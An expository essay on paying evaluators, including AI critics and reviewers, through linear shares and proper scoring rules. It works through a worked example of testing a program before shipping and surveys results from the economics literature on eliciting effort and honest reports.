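# Linear shares and proper scoring rules as payment for AI evaluators and critics

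## The problem of paying for a judgment

In economics, the principal-expert problem is how to pay someone to find something out when the payer cannot check how hard that person looked. The *principal* is the party who pays, makes the decision and bears the consequences. An *evaluator* is any person or AI system that the principal pays for a judgment; economists usually write "expert". A company faces this problem when it asks business-school professors which of several products to develop, and a senior partner in a venture capital firm faces it when relying on a junior colleague's view of a start-up.

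Economists and computer scientists have developed two main ways of paying for such advice. A *linear share* gives the evaluator a fixed fraction of whatever the principal's decision earns. Under a *proper scoring rule*, the evaluator reports a probability and is paid by a formula that compares it with the truth. The formula is designed so that the evaluator maximises its expected payment by reporting its real belief.

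### Hidden effort, unverifiable findings

Both schemes address what economists call *moral hazard*. The evaluator's effort is hidden, so pay can depend only on reports and results. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) introduces the problem with a website owner who offers a freelance designer a lump sum. The owner benefits from careful work, but the designer earns the same for a careless job. Paying by results helps, but results are a noisy measure of effort. As *Robust Incentives for Effort* (Carroll, 2013) points out, a consultant may try hard and fail because the problem is difficult, or stumble on a good answer without trying.

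Advice is harder to pay for than a product such as a website. Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, separates workers, whose effort goes directly into the product, from experts, whose effort only produces information for a decision. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, explains what this means for pay. A consultant's market study tells the firm whether its product is likely to be profitable but doesn't make it more profitable, so a bonus paid whenever the product does well, whatever the consultant wrote, gives him no reason to do the study. His pay has to depend on how his report compares with the facts.

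The principal cannot verify the finding either. If the expert reports "I tested it and found nothing wrong", she can't tell whether anyone ran a test. She also may not know which tests exist, how reliable they are, or what they cost. These facts make up the *information structure*. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principal never learns the information structure or how much the expert spent. They note that the problem would be easy if she could observe the spending, because she could reimburse it and add a small bonus tied to what was left over for her.

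An AI evaluator can be a reviewer, a critic or a debater. A reviewer gives a verdict on a piece of work. A critic looks for particular faults and reports them. A debater argues for one answer while an opponent argues for another, and a judge picks between them. Dütting and colleagues hold that moral hazard arises in delegating to AI agents just as it does with humans. However, a reward in training differs from money, and that difference will need separate treatment.

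### A program to ship or hold

Suppose a principal has a program that is either sound or flawed, with probability 1/2 each. She can ship it or hold it back.

| | Program is sound | Program is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | +100 | −100 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

A critic can run a test on the program. The test costs the critic 3, in the same units as the payoffs, and gives the right answer 80% of the time whether the program is sound or flawed. The principal sees only the critic's report, not the test or its outcome.

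The *prior belief* is the probability one assigns before seeing any evidence, here 1/2 that the program is sound. The *posterior belief* is the probability after seeing the evidence. Suppose there are 100 such programs, 50 sound and 50 flawed, and the test passes 40 of the sound ones and 10 of the flawed ones. Of the 50 programs that pass, 40 are sound, so the posterior after a pass is 0.8. Of the 50 that fail, 10 are sound, so the posterior after a fail is 0.2.

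Without the test, shipping brings ½ × 100 − ½ × 100 = 0 on average, no better than holding. After a pass, shipping brings 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. After a fail it would bring −60, so the principal holds and gets 0. Passes and fails are equally likely, which gives

v = ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30.

This v is the *value of information*: the expected gain from deciding with the test instead of without it, before anyone has paid for the test. (A test that never erred would be worth 50. The missing 20 come in equal parts from flawed programs that pass and sound ones that fail.)

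The *first-best* is what the principal would get if she could see and command the critic's effort and had to reimburse only its cost. Here that is 30 − 3 = 27. If several tests were available, she would choose the one with the largest value minus cost, and if the only test cost 35, she would run none.

Some further terms are needed when the principal cannot command the effort. *Risk neutrality* means caring only about average payoffs, so that a 50% chance of 10 is worth the same as a certain 5. The example assumes both parties are risk neutral. *Participation* is the condition that the evaluator expects to do at least as well by accepting the contract as by turning it down. If turning it down is worth zero, a critic that runs the test must expect at least 3 in pay. *Limited liability* means that pay can never fall below zero, so the principal can withhold a reward but cannot charge the evaluator.

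Without limited liability, the problem nearly disappears. The principal could sell the program to the critic for 27 and let the critic keep whatever it earns. A critic that runs the test and follows it then expects 30 − 3 − 27 = 0, which is just enough to accept. A critic that skips the test expects −27. So the critic runs the test, and the principal gets her full 27 without observing its effort. But one time in ten the test passes a flawed program, and the critic loses 130 on a job that cost it 3. Dütting and colleagues describe "selling the project to the agent" as a trivial but unrealistic solution, because the principal usually has more money than the agent. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) reaches a similar result in a broader setting. A principal can attain the first-best with a risk-neutral expert if the penalties can be large enough, even though the contract cannot depend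 on how he learns or what he discovers. In that model it is also enough that learning costs him little, or that she does not ask him to learn too much.

If the principal cannot impose penalties, the evaluator needs no extra incentive to participate because, as Xia observes, it can always accept, do nothing and lose nothing. But the principal must then motivate effort with rewards alone. An evaluator that did no work will sometimes collect those rewards by luck, so the principal generally has to offer more than the work costs. The evaluator's *rent* is its expected pay minus the cost of its effort, and "overpayment" in this subject means this rent.

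*Regret* is the first-best result minus what the principal keeps under the contract she actually uses. Suppose a contract gets the critic to run the test for an average payment of 8. The rent is 5, the principal keeps 22, and her regret is 27 − 22 = 5. If she instead offers too little for the critic to run the test, she pays nothing and the rent is zero, but she is back to guessing and her regret is the full 27. Her wage bill does not show this larger loss.

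### Effort, honesty, decisions and cost

A payment scheme for advice has four aims: to get the evaluator to do the work, to get an honest report of the findings, to lead to a good decision, and to keep the cost low. A contract can easily meet some of these aims and fail the others.

A flat fee of 3 is the lowest payment the critic will accept. It gives the critic no reason to lie, but also no reason to run the test, because the critic is paid either way. A principal who follows untested advice ends up with −3 on average.

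A bonus for recommending sound programs gives the critic no reason to run the test or report the result honestly. Suppose the critic earns 10 whenever it says "ship" and the program proves sound. If it says "ship" without testing, it collects the bonus half the time, for an average of 5. If it runs the test and reports honestly, it collects only when a sound program passes, which happens 40% of the time, so it averages 4, or 1 after paying 3 for the test. Raising the bonus does not help, since half of any bonus is more than 40% of it. A critic that has seen the program fail the test also does better by lying, since "ship" still has a 20% chance of earning the bonus and "hold" has none. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (Keppo and Li, 2025) makes the same point about junior staff in investment firms: paying only for investments that do well encourages exaggerated optimism, and paying only for caution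 encourages pessimism. The paper proposes rewarding advice that matches the outcome, whether that is "invest" with a high return or "pass" with a low one.

If the critic already knew the answer and had no stake in the decision, a tiny reward for accuracy would be enough to make it report honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that the theory of eliciting existing information permits payments as small as a trillionth of the principal's profit. But such a payment will not cover a test that costs 3. Carroll complained in 2013 that most of the work on scoring rules and prediction markets concerned people truthfully reporting what they already knew, with little on how to motivate them to learn more. Later research has taken up that question, but proving that a rule is proper still does not show whether anyone will do the work.

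A contract that makes a test worth running must also make it worth acting on the result, because a critic that planned to say "ship" whatever the test showed would have no reason to run it. Xia finds that this holds quite generally in his model. Once the contract makes the desired research the expert's best choice, the principal doesn't have to pay extra for truthful reporting. This result covers only research the expert has yet to do. It doesn't apply to an evaluator with a private interest in the program shipping, because the model leaves out such interests.

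An honest and diligent evaluator can still be useless if it studies the wrong thing. Suppose the principal pays for accurate forecasts about the program in general. The evaluator may find it easier to predict the program's running time than its soundness, but even an excellent forecast of the running time doesn't help the principal decide whether to ship the program or hold it. So the payment scheme needs to treat good decisions as a separate aim from accuracy.

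Finally, the principal has to weigh accuracy against its cost. In Keppo and Li's model, the evaluator chooses how accurate to be, and each further gain in accuracy costs at least as much as the one before. Past some point, the extra pay needed to induce more accuracy exceeds what the better decisions bring in, so the principal's best contract may deliberately stop short of the most accurate signal.

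### What comes to light afterwards

How well paying for a judgment can work depends on what the principal observes after she decides. Zermeño Vallés contrasts two cases. In one, an expert advises a gambler on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers, and everybody learns who won however the gambler bet. In the other, an expert advises on whether to undertake a project, and nobody learns whether it would succeed unless it goes ahead.

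The program can fall into either case. If the principal has it independently audited whether or not she ships it, she always learns whether it is flawed. If she relies on users to find any flaws, she learns this only by shipping it. A program she holds back is never tested, and its result is 0 whether it is sound or flawed.

Theorists make different assumptions about what the principal learns afterwards, which matters when comparing their results. Keppo and Li let the principal see how declined investments turned out, because a competitor may fund the start-up or it may later go public. Carroll (2019), in *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, also assumes that the true state is revealed afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow payment to depend only on the report and on the outcome of the project that the principal pursued. Xia considers an intermediate case, in which a product's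 long-run profitability may take years to emerge but the consultant must be paid sooner, so the contract depends on early sales figures or customer surveys that are imperfect evidence of profitability.

The principal can always compute a linear share, because it depends only on the result of the decision. If she holds a program, it earns 0, and the critic's share is 0. An ordinary scoring rule compares the critic's forecast with the truth. When only shipping reveals whether a program is sound, the principal can't score forecasts about programs she holds. If the critic runs the test and she follows its advice, that is half of its forecasts. She can still pay for a recommendation to hold, but she has to pay the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

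## Proper scoring rules and the incentive to investigate

Suppose an auditor checks every program, whether or not the principal ships it, so that she can always score the critic's forecast against the truth. Let r be the reported probability that the program is sound, and let S(r, sound) and S(r, flawed) be the payments in the two cases. A critic whose real belief is p expects

p × S(r, sound) + (1 − p) × S(r, flawed).

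The rule is *proper* if, for every belief p, the report r = p gives the highest expected payment. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives less. If the rule is proper but not strictly proper, an honest report is a best choice, but another report may do equally well.

The most obvious schedule pays the critic r if the program is sound and 1 − r if it is flawed, where r is the critic's reported probability that the program is sound. More confidence in the truth then brings more pay, but the schedule is not proper. A critic that believes the program is sound with probability 0.8 expects 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r, which is highest at r = 1, so it will report 1 instead of 0.8.

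### Two rules that reward honesty

The *quadratic rule*, also known as the Brier score, charges for the square of the error. With x = 1 for a sound program and x = 0 for a flawed one, it pays

S(r, x) = 1 − (x − r)².

The squared error that a critic with belief p expects is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

(Both sides multiply out to p − 2pr + r².) The critic's report doesn't affect p(1 − p), which depends only on its belief. The term (r − p)² is zero when the critic reports honestly and positive otherwise, so only the honest report maximizes its expected payment, and the rule is strictly proper. A critic that believes 0.8 and reports 0.8 earns 0.96 if the program is sound and 0.36 if it is flawed, or 0.84 on average. If it reports 1 instead, it earns 1 or 0, which averages 0.8. Exaggerating lowers its average payment by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 by which it exaggerated.

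The *logarithmic rule* pays ln r if the program is sound and ln(1 − r) if it is flawed. The expected payment, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), rises with r until r reaches p and then falls, so this rule is also strictly proper. It is much harsher on false confidence. A forecaster who gives an event probability 0 and then sees it happen receives a score of minus infinity (Frongillo and Kash, 2012, *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*). No fixed top-up can therefore satisfy limited liability unless the principal also bars reports close to 0 and 1.

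### The curve behind every proper rule

Let G(p) be the expected pay of a critic that assigns probability p and reports it honestly. John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971 showed that every proper rule has a *convex* G and that every convex G yields a proper rule. A curve is convex if it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Examples are G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) for the quadratic rule and G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for the logarithmic rule.

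G must be convex because it is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, one for each possible report. Under the quadratic rule, for example, a report of 0.8 pays 0.96 if the program is sound and 0.36 if it is flawed. The expected payment for that report, plotted against the critic's true belief p, is a straight line from 0.36 at p = 0 to 0.96 at p = 1. Every other report has its own line, and at each belief the critic can pick whichever line is highest. Under a proper rule, the honest report's line is at least as high as any other at every belief, so G follows the upper edge. Such an edge is always convex, and Frongillo and Kash trace the role of convexity in the whole theory of truthful reporting to this fact.

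The converse is a recipe for making rules. Draw any convex curve G, and at each r lay a straight line that touches the curve there and never rises above it. Pay the critic the height of that line at its right-hand end if the program is sound, and the height at its left-hand end if it is flawed. With G′(r) for the slope of the line, the payments are

S(r, sound) = G(r) + G′(r)(1 − r)
S(r, flawed) = G(r) − G′(r)r.

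If a critic believes p but reports r, its expected payment is the height at p of the line that touches the curve G at r, which is at most G(p). If it reports p, its expected payment is exactly G(p). When the curve has no straight stretches, every dishonest report has a lower expected payment than the honest one, so the rule is strictly proper.

The lines must touch the curve without crossing it. The naive rule that paid r or 1 − r is not proper, even though its honest pay, p² + (1 − p)², is convex. At a belief of 0.8, an honest report earns 0.68 on average, but reporting r = 1 earns 0.8, so the line for r = 1 passes above the curve there.

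### Paying for the work

Multiplying the quadratic rule by a trillionth leaves it strictly proper, but the payment is then too small to cover the cost of the test. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) point out in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* that all proper rules reward a forecaster for reporting its actual belief, but they differ in how strongly they reward it for making that belief more precise.

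The curve G shows how strongly. A critic that skips the test reports its prior and expects G(prior). If it runs the test, it will end up with one of several posteriors and expects the average of G over them. The test is worth running if

E[G(posterior)] − G(prior) ≥ c,

where E stands for the average over what the test may show and c is its cost. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, call the left-hand side the information gain. The posteriors always average out to the prior (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.2 is 0.5), so if G were a straight line the gain would be zero. Only the bend in the curve pays for work. An extra payment that depends on the audit alone, and not on the report, adds the same amount to both terms and drops out.

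The principal's value of information has the same form. A principal with belief p gets the larger of 200p − 100 from shipping and 0 from holding. This payoff is a convex function of p with a corner at ½, and v = 30 is its average over the posteriors minus its value at the prior. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) uses this shared form to analyse decisions with the mathematics of scoring rules.

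The simplest way to pay the critic is a fixed bonus R for a correct call. The critic says "sound" or "flawed" and collects R if the audit agrees. This is a proper rule, though not a strictly proper one, if the principal reads any report of ½ or more as "sound" and any lower report as "flawed". Without the test, the critic is right half the time and expects 0.5R. With the test it expects 0.8R. The incentive is 0.3R, and since the test costs 3, the bonus has to be R = 10. (At exactly 10 the critic is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it then does the work.)

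The scaled-up quadratic rule pays R(1 − squared error). A critic that reports ½ without testing has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the audit finds, so it earns 0.75R. A critic that runs the test earns 0.84R on average. The incentive to test is only 0.09R, so R has to be about 33.3 for testing to be worthwhile.

R here is the most the critic can earn, not its average pay. When expected pay is plotted against the critic's belief, the curves for the two rules have the same height and slope at beliefs of 0 and 1. The bonus curve changes slope only at ½, the critic's belief before the test, while the quadratic curve spreads the same total change in slope evenly over all beliefs. The quadratic rule therefore pays a critic quite well even if it skips the test, so the critic gains less by running it.

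The gap widens as tests become less reliable. If a test is right with probability ½ + d, the incentive is dR under the bonus and d²R under the quadratic rule. For a test that costs 3, this gives:

| The test is right | R needed, bonus for a correct call | R needed, quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 30 | 300 |
| 80% of the time | 10 | 33.3 |
| Always | 6 | 12 |

The 60% test would still be worth 10 to the principal, well above its cost. But she would have to stake 300 to get the test done under the quadratic rule, on a program that can earn her at most 100.

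### The best rule under a cap

No rule with the same maximum payment would do better than the bonus in this example. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, prove a general result of this kind. Their forecaster makes a single choice, to exert effort or not, and the payment must always lie between zero and a cap. Without a cap the question would have no answer, since the principal could strengthen any incentive by multiplying the payments. For forecasts of the mean of a single quantity, they show that the best G is V-shaped, with its kink at the prior mean. (For a quantity that is either 1 or 0, the mean is just the probability of 1.)

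The reason is that any convex G that respects the cap can be replaced by two straight lines, one on each side of the prior, that match G's height at the prior and at both ends. A convex curve lies on or below such lines, so the critic now earns at least as much at every posterior and the same as before at the prior. The lines are also no steeper at the ends than G, so the payments stay within the cap.

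With a cap of 1 and a prior mean μ, Li and colleagues put the largest possible incentive at

E[max(posterior − μ, 0)] / max(μ, 1 − μ).

In the example, the posterior is 0.3 above the prior half the time, an average of 0.15, which gives 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. The bonus for a correct call reaches this maximum, so R = 10 is the smallest cap at which a scoring rule can get the critic to run the test.

The bonus puts the kink at ½, but it belongs at the prior. The difference matters when the prior is lopsided. Suppose that nine programs in ten are sound, and that shipping a flawed one costs the principal 400 instead of 100. The same 80% test is then worth 14 to her, because it lets her hold the programs that fail. But a critic paid for correct calls has no use for the test, however large the bonus, because it would be right 80% of the time by following the test and 90% of the time by calling every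 program sound.

The V with a kink at 0.9 pays R for a report below 0.9 if the program proves flawed, and R/9 for a report of 0.9 or above if it proves sound. An idle critic expects 0.1R whichever side of 0.9 it reports. A critic that runs the test and reports honestly earns R on the 8% of programs that are flawed and fail, and R/9 on the 72% that are sound and pass, so it expects 0.16R. The incentive to run the test is therefore 0.06R, and a cap of 50 is enough. Li and colleagues, who were considering how to grade students' peer reviews, describe good rules as rewarding a grader for spotting the rarer mistakes.

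The shape of this rule depends only on the prior mean, which the principal could estimate from past audits, and not on how reliable the test is. The size of R depends on both the test's reliability and the critic's cost. A principal who knows neither can still offer the best-shaped rule for whatever cap she is willing to set, which makes the incentive as likely as possible to cover the critic's cost.

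V-shaped rules also have the drawback of being only weakly proper. A critic that believes 0.8 expects the same bonus whether it reports 0.8 or 0.6, since both count as "sound". If the principal needs the exact number, she can mix in a little of a strictly proper rule, which Li and colleagues note barely weakens the incentive. For example, a payment that is 99% bonus and 1% quadratic gives an incentive of 0.2979R, which raises the required R from 10 to about 10.07.

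The quadratic rule used alone does worse in their paper. Again with a cap of 1, let k be the incentive under the best rule for the case at hand. The quadratic rule always gives an incentive of at least k², and in the worst cases it gives exactly k². The running example is one of these cases, with an incentive of 0.3 under the best rule and 0.09 under the quadratic rule. As k approaches zero, so does the ratio of k² to k, so the quadratic rule can give an arbitrarily small fraction of the best rule's incentive.

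A principal who doesn't know the prior, however, doesn't know where to put the kink. Any single rule that she fixes in advance has a limited amount of bend, so it will do badly for priors where its curve is nearly straight. Li and colleagues show that no such rule can guarantee more than 32k², so the guarantee of the quadratic rule is within a constant factor of the best available, though a factor of 32 is large for somebody writing a contract. Chen and Yu add that any curve with enough bend everywhere has a guarantee of the same kind.

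### Why other models favour other rules

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about the best rule, mostly because they give the evaluator a different task or place different limits on the principal.

Zermeño Vallés also arrives at the V-shaped rule. In his model the principal knows the expert's cost of effort and chooses among effort levels. According to Li and colleagues, he looks for the rule that obtains a given level for the lowest expected payment, whereas they look for the strongest incentive under a cap. If the truth always becomes known, his best contract for the basketball expert is a choice between two tickets, one that pays only if the Celtics win and one that pays only if the Lakers win. For the critic, the tickets would be on "sound" and "flawed".

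When the principal knows exactly what the evaluator could learn, Chen and Yu also derive a V, but a steeper one. They require only that an honest evaluator's expected pay stay between 0 and 1, whereas Li and colleagues limit every payment. In the running example, Chen and Yu's rule pays R for a correct call and takes R away for a wrong one. This doubles the incentive to 0.6R, so R = 5 would be enough, but the critic would have to pay 5 whenever it is wrong, which limited liability forbids. The looser limit also allows the logarithmic rule, which a limit on every payment excludes.

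Neyman and colleagues study the case where the evaluator can go on learning. A forecaster must predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can flip it today as often as he likes, at a fixed cost per flip. A bonus for the correct call works poorly. After 80 heads in 100 flips, one more flip can't change his call, so he stops. To keep him flipping, the curve needs some bend wherever his belief may settle. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) summarises their solution, which gives each proper rule a number measuring the expected error of the final forecast when the forecaster flips only as long as another flip is worth its cost to him. They then find the rule with the lowest number. The ranking holds in the limit as the cost per flip approaches zero. Li and colleagues object that in this limit the forecaster learns nearly everything under any of the rules, so the choice among them affects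 only small remaining errors. When there is a single costly test, the choice of rule can determine whether the evaluator runs it at all.

Chen and Yu's results on the quadratic and logarithmic rules also concern long sequences of small observations. They assume that the principal knows only a set of possible information structures and wants the largest incentive in the worst of them. When an observation changes the belief only slightly, the incentive to make it is roughly half the curvature of G at the current belief times the variance of the change. Suppose the principal knows a minimum for that variance but nothing about where the belief will be. The worst case is then the belief at which G curves least, so she should give G the same curvature everywhere. A quadratic G does this, and it is the only smooth curve that is optimal as the observations become small.

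Suppose instead that she knows the observations are flips of a coin. A flip moves the belief less when the coin is already known to be heavily biased, because the variance of the move is proportional to p(1 − p). The logarithmic curve has curvature 1/(p(1 − p)), which cancels this factor and makes the next flip equally rewarding at every belief. Chen and Yu prove that the logarithmic rule is the optimal one in this setting. If the principal has a short list of possible tests, she can compute the best rule by linear programming. Its curve consists of several straight pieces joined at kinks, whose positions depend on the tests.

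Kent Osband's *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989) also arrives at a quadratic rule. His forecaster buys precision at a constant cost per unit, and Zermeño Vallés observes that the principal's main difficulty is not knowing that cost. Li and colleagues attribute the quadratic form to further conditions that Osband places on the rule. The quadratic rule is the best among those that meet these conditions, so a V-shaped rule can still be better in a model without them.

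So if the critic has only one test to run, the principal should choose a curve with a kink at the prior. If the critic can always write another test case, the principal should choose a curve that bends throughout.

### Evaluators who dislike risk

All of this assumes an evaluator that cares only about its average pay. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows how easily honest reporting fails without that assumption. Under the quadratic rule with R = 33.3, a critic that has just seen a program pass the test and honestly reports 0.8 gets 32 if the program is sound and 12 if it is flawed, an average of 28. If it reports ½, it gets 25 for certain. A sufficiently risk-averse critic takes the 25, and if it plans to report ½ whatever the test shows, it has no reason to run the test. Milder risk aversion distorts reports less. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller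 (2012) found that risk-averse forecasters shift their reports towards even odds.

The bonus for a correct call doesn't have this problem, because it pays only R or 0, so anyone who prefers more money to less will make the call that is more likely to be right. Liu and Saona model risk aversion with the utility function −e^(−θz), where z is the money received and a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. They prove that any rule that uses the report and stays proper for every θ must work like this bonus, paying a fixed higher amount if the state reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't. The only exception is some freedom in how to treat reports of complete certainty.

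The only informative rule that is safe against any degree of risk aversion reveals only which state the critic thinks more likely. Its kink must also be at ½, so it gives the critic no incentive to run the 80% test in the case where nine programs in ten are sound.

There are two ways around this. The first, which Liu and Saona credit to Nicolas Lambert, is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. If the quadratic score sets the probability of winning, a critic that wants the best chance of the prize reports its exact belief, however risk-averse it is. The second, if the principal knows θ, is to adjust each payment for it. Liu and Saona find that the strongest incentive under a cap still comes from a rule with a single kink at the prior, with payments that depend only on the prior and θ.

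Risk aversion can strengthen or weaken the incentive to investigate. In one example, a test is right 75% of the time and a correct call pays 1. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to 0.25 for the test, and an agent with risk-aversion coefficient θ = ln 2 would pay up to about 0.263. Without the test, a call is right half the time, so the test makes the agent's income safer as well as larger on average. But as θ grows large, the incentive falls toward zero, because a very risk-averse agent considers only the worst outcome, which is a payment of zero with or without the test.

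By the same calculation, the critic's incentive to run the 80% test stays below (ln 2.5)/θ, or about 0.92/θ, however large the bonus. The test costs 3, so once θ reaches about 0.31, no bonus is large enough. A critic with that θ is strongly risk-averse and would swap a 50% chance of 10 for a certain 2.1. At a prior of ½ the bonus is also the best rule under any cap, so no other scoring rule with capped, non-negative payments would get this critic to run the test either. Similarly, Whitmeyer and Zhang find that without limited liability, even large penalties do not secure the first-best with a risk-averse expert, because a contract that makes him learn also exposes him to risk.

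## Linear shares and protection against the unknown

In the running example, a bonus of 10 for a correct call gets the critic to run the test because it has no other way to investigate. Suppose it can also skim the code at no cost and reach the right verdict 55% of the time. Skimming then earns it 5.5 on average. The test, which is right 80% of the time, earns it 8 minus the cost of 3, or 5, so the critic skims. The principal then pays 5.5 on average for a verdict that is worth 5 to her. A bonus of just over 12 would get the critic to test again, but she would have to know about the skim to set that bonus.

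Gabriel Carroll studied which contract guarantees a principal the most when she knows only some of the actions available to an agent, the economists' term for anyone a principal hires. In the simplest setting, the answer is a linear share.

### A guarantee from one known action

The example in Carroll's 2013 overview concerns an agent who produces output directly, not advice. The principal knows one action he can take, which yields 90 on average and costs him 10. He may have other options that she can't foresee. She offers him one third of whatever he produces, and can then reason as follows:

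1. The agent can take the known action and earn a third of 90, minus 10, which is 20.
2. He cares only about his average pay minus his costs. If he does something else, it must therefore bring him at least 20 after costs.
3. No action has a negative cost, so his pay before costs is also at least 20.
4. The principal keeps two thirds of the output, twice what the agent receives, so she keeps at least 40 on average.

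The argument does not depend on any information about the unknown actions. If the agent takes the known action, the principal keeps 60. Her worst case is that he has an action that takes no effort and yields just over 60. It would earn him just over 20, so he would choose it, and she would keep just over 40.

### Why the best guarantee is linear

Other contracts also give guarantees. Suppose the known action always yields 90, and the principal pays a bonus of 30 whenever output reaches 45. The known action again earns the agent 20 after costs. But the agent might also have a free action that yields 45 slightly more than two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. That would earn him just over 20. Average output would be about 30, so the principal would keep only about 10.

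Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, proves that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one. The proof takes any contract with a positive guarantee and constructs a linear contract that does at least as well. On a graph of pay against output, the bonus contract is flat at 0 up to an output of 45 and flat at 30 from there on. Every action gives an average output and an average pay, and the possible pairs fill the region spanned by the graph. The agent can insist on 20, so the principal's worst case is the point with average pay of 20 and the lowest output.

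We can draw a straight line that touches the region at this worst point and has the rest of the region below it. In the example, the line starts at zero and passes through the corner where output is 45 and pay is 30. This line is a contract that pays the agent two thirds of output. It never pays him less than the bonus does, yet it guarantees the principal more. He can now secure 60 − 10 = 50, and she keeps half as much as he is paid, so she is sure of at least 25 instead of 10. Her guarantee improves because the higher pay raises what the agent can secure, and he can earn that pay only by producing output in proportion.

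A share of two thirds is still too generous. If the known action yields Y on average and costs c, a share α guarantees the principal

(1 − α)(Y − c/α).

This guarantee is largest when α = √(c/Y). With Carroll's numbers, that share is √(10/90) = 1/3, and it guarantees the principal 40, the most any single contract can guarantee. A share of one ninth would just cover the agent's cost. The principal would then keep 80 if the agent had no other options, but the guarantee would be zero.

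The theorem addresses the old question of why contracts that pay a fixed percentage are common when textbook models often recommend complicated schemes that depend on fine details of the job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested in 1987 that linear contracts are popular because they are robust, and they doubted that a model with fully specified probabilities could show this well. In *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, Carroll and Meng (2016) study another possible source of this robustness: a linear contract gives the same incentive for effort at every level of output. A target bonus, by contrast, gives an agent no reason to keep working after passing the target or losing all hope of reaching it.

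### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem assumes that both parties are risk neutral. If they aren't, but the principal knows their utility functions, Carroll reports that a similar argument gives a contract that is linear in their utilities instead of in money. The theorem also requires limited liability. Without it, the principal could sell the project to the agent for 80, the whole surplus from the known action, and no contract could guarantee her more.

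She also judges each contract by its worst case. She assigns no probabilities to the existence of unknown actions, but she and the agent agree on the probability of each outcome given an action.

The third step of the argument fails if an action can benefit the agent privately. Carroll notes that the model can accommodate small private benefits but doesn't suit an agent who might steal the whole output. An evaluator that gains from a particular verdict would cause the same problem, because it could accept low pay from the contract to get that verdict.

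Some other changes leave the result intact. If the principal must also promise the agent a minimum expected payoff, the best contract is still linear. Offering a menu of contracts, so that agents with different hidden options can choose among them, does not improve the guarantee. Daniel Walton and Carroll extended the approach to a wider class of problems in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (2022), which Carroll's website also lists under its earlier title, *When Are Robust Contracts Linear?*

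### From output to advice

Carroll's 2019 paper applies the same reasoning to an expert who investigates before the principal decides. The principal knows some of the investigations the expert could carry out, including what each costs and how it might change his beliefs, but there may be others she doesn't know about. The truth always becomes known afterwards, and the expert's pay can never be negative.

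A plain share would break that last condition in the running example. Shipping a flawed program loses the principal 100, so a critic with a tenth of the result would owe 10. The contract therefore adds a term that depends only on the state (here, whether the program is sound or flawed). The critic can't influence the state, so the term doesn't affect its incentives. The term can also reduce the critic's pay. If every decision earns at least 100 in some state, the principal can subtract 100 from her result in that state before calculating the critic's share.

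With α = 0.1, an added 10 for every flawed program is just enough to prevent negative pay:

| | Program is sound | Program is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Critic says "ship" | 10 + 0 = 10 | −10 + 10 = 0 |
| Critic says "hold" | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

This is the bonus of 10 for a correct call, so in the running example a linear share and the best scoring rule under a cap are the same contract.

A principal who is worried about unknown shortcuts can offer a larger share. With α = 0.2, the bonus for a correct call is 20, and the known test earns the critic 16 − 3 = 13. The critic will therefore choose something else only if it pays at least 13 on average. The added term pays 20 on the half of programs that are flawed, which averages 10. The other 3 or more must come from the critic's fifth of the result, so the result averages at least 15. In the worst case, the principal gets 15, pays 13 and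 keeps 2.

The table shows what the principal keeps on average if the critic can choose between the test and a free skim.

| The free skim is right | Bonus of 10 | Bonus of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No skim available | 22 | 14 |
| 51% of the time | −4.1 | 14 |
| 55% of the time | −0.5 | 14 |
| 66% of the time | 9.4 | 2.8 |

The larger bonus is sometimes worse for the principal. If the critic has no shortcut, the principal pays 8 more for the same test. If the skim is right 66% of the time, the critic skims under either bonus, and the smaller one is cheaper. But the larger bonus always leaves the principal with at least 2, whereas the smaller one can leave her with close to −5.

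A guarantee of 2 is small for a test worth 30, and even the best share, about 0.19, raises it only to 2.02. Most of the expense comes from the added term, which the principal pays even to a critic that does nothing.

### Basing pay on fewer decisions

Carroll showed in 2019 that, under quite general conditions, the best guarantee comes from a *restricted-investment contract*, which can reduce this expense. The principal selects a subset of her possible decisions, and the expert names the best decision overall and the best one within the subset. The principal follows the first recommendation but bases the expert's pay on the second. He receives a fixed share of what the second decision would have earned in the state that occurred, plus a term that depends on the state.

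Suppose the principal can also sell the program with a warranty. This earns 110 if the program is sound and loses 300 if it is flawed, so it is her best option only when she is more than about 95% sure the program is sound. If the critic's pay can depend on the warranty option, the principal has to protect the critic against a share of the 300 loss. With α = 0.2, the added term for a flawed program rises from 20 to 60. The average pay of a critic that runs the 80% test then rises from 16 to 36, which is more than the test is worth. The critic's incentive to run the test stays at 6, because the test never makes it confident enough to recommend the warranty.

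The principal should therefore base the critic's pay on "ship" and "hold" alone. She can still offer the warranty. If the critic finds evidence that makes it 99% sure, it can name "warranty" as the best decision and "ship" as the best restricted one. The first answer doesn't affect its pay, so it has no reason to lie there. But the critic has no stake in the extra profit from a warranty, so it has less reason to look for evidence that strong.

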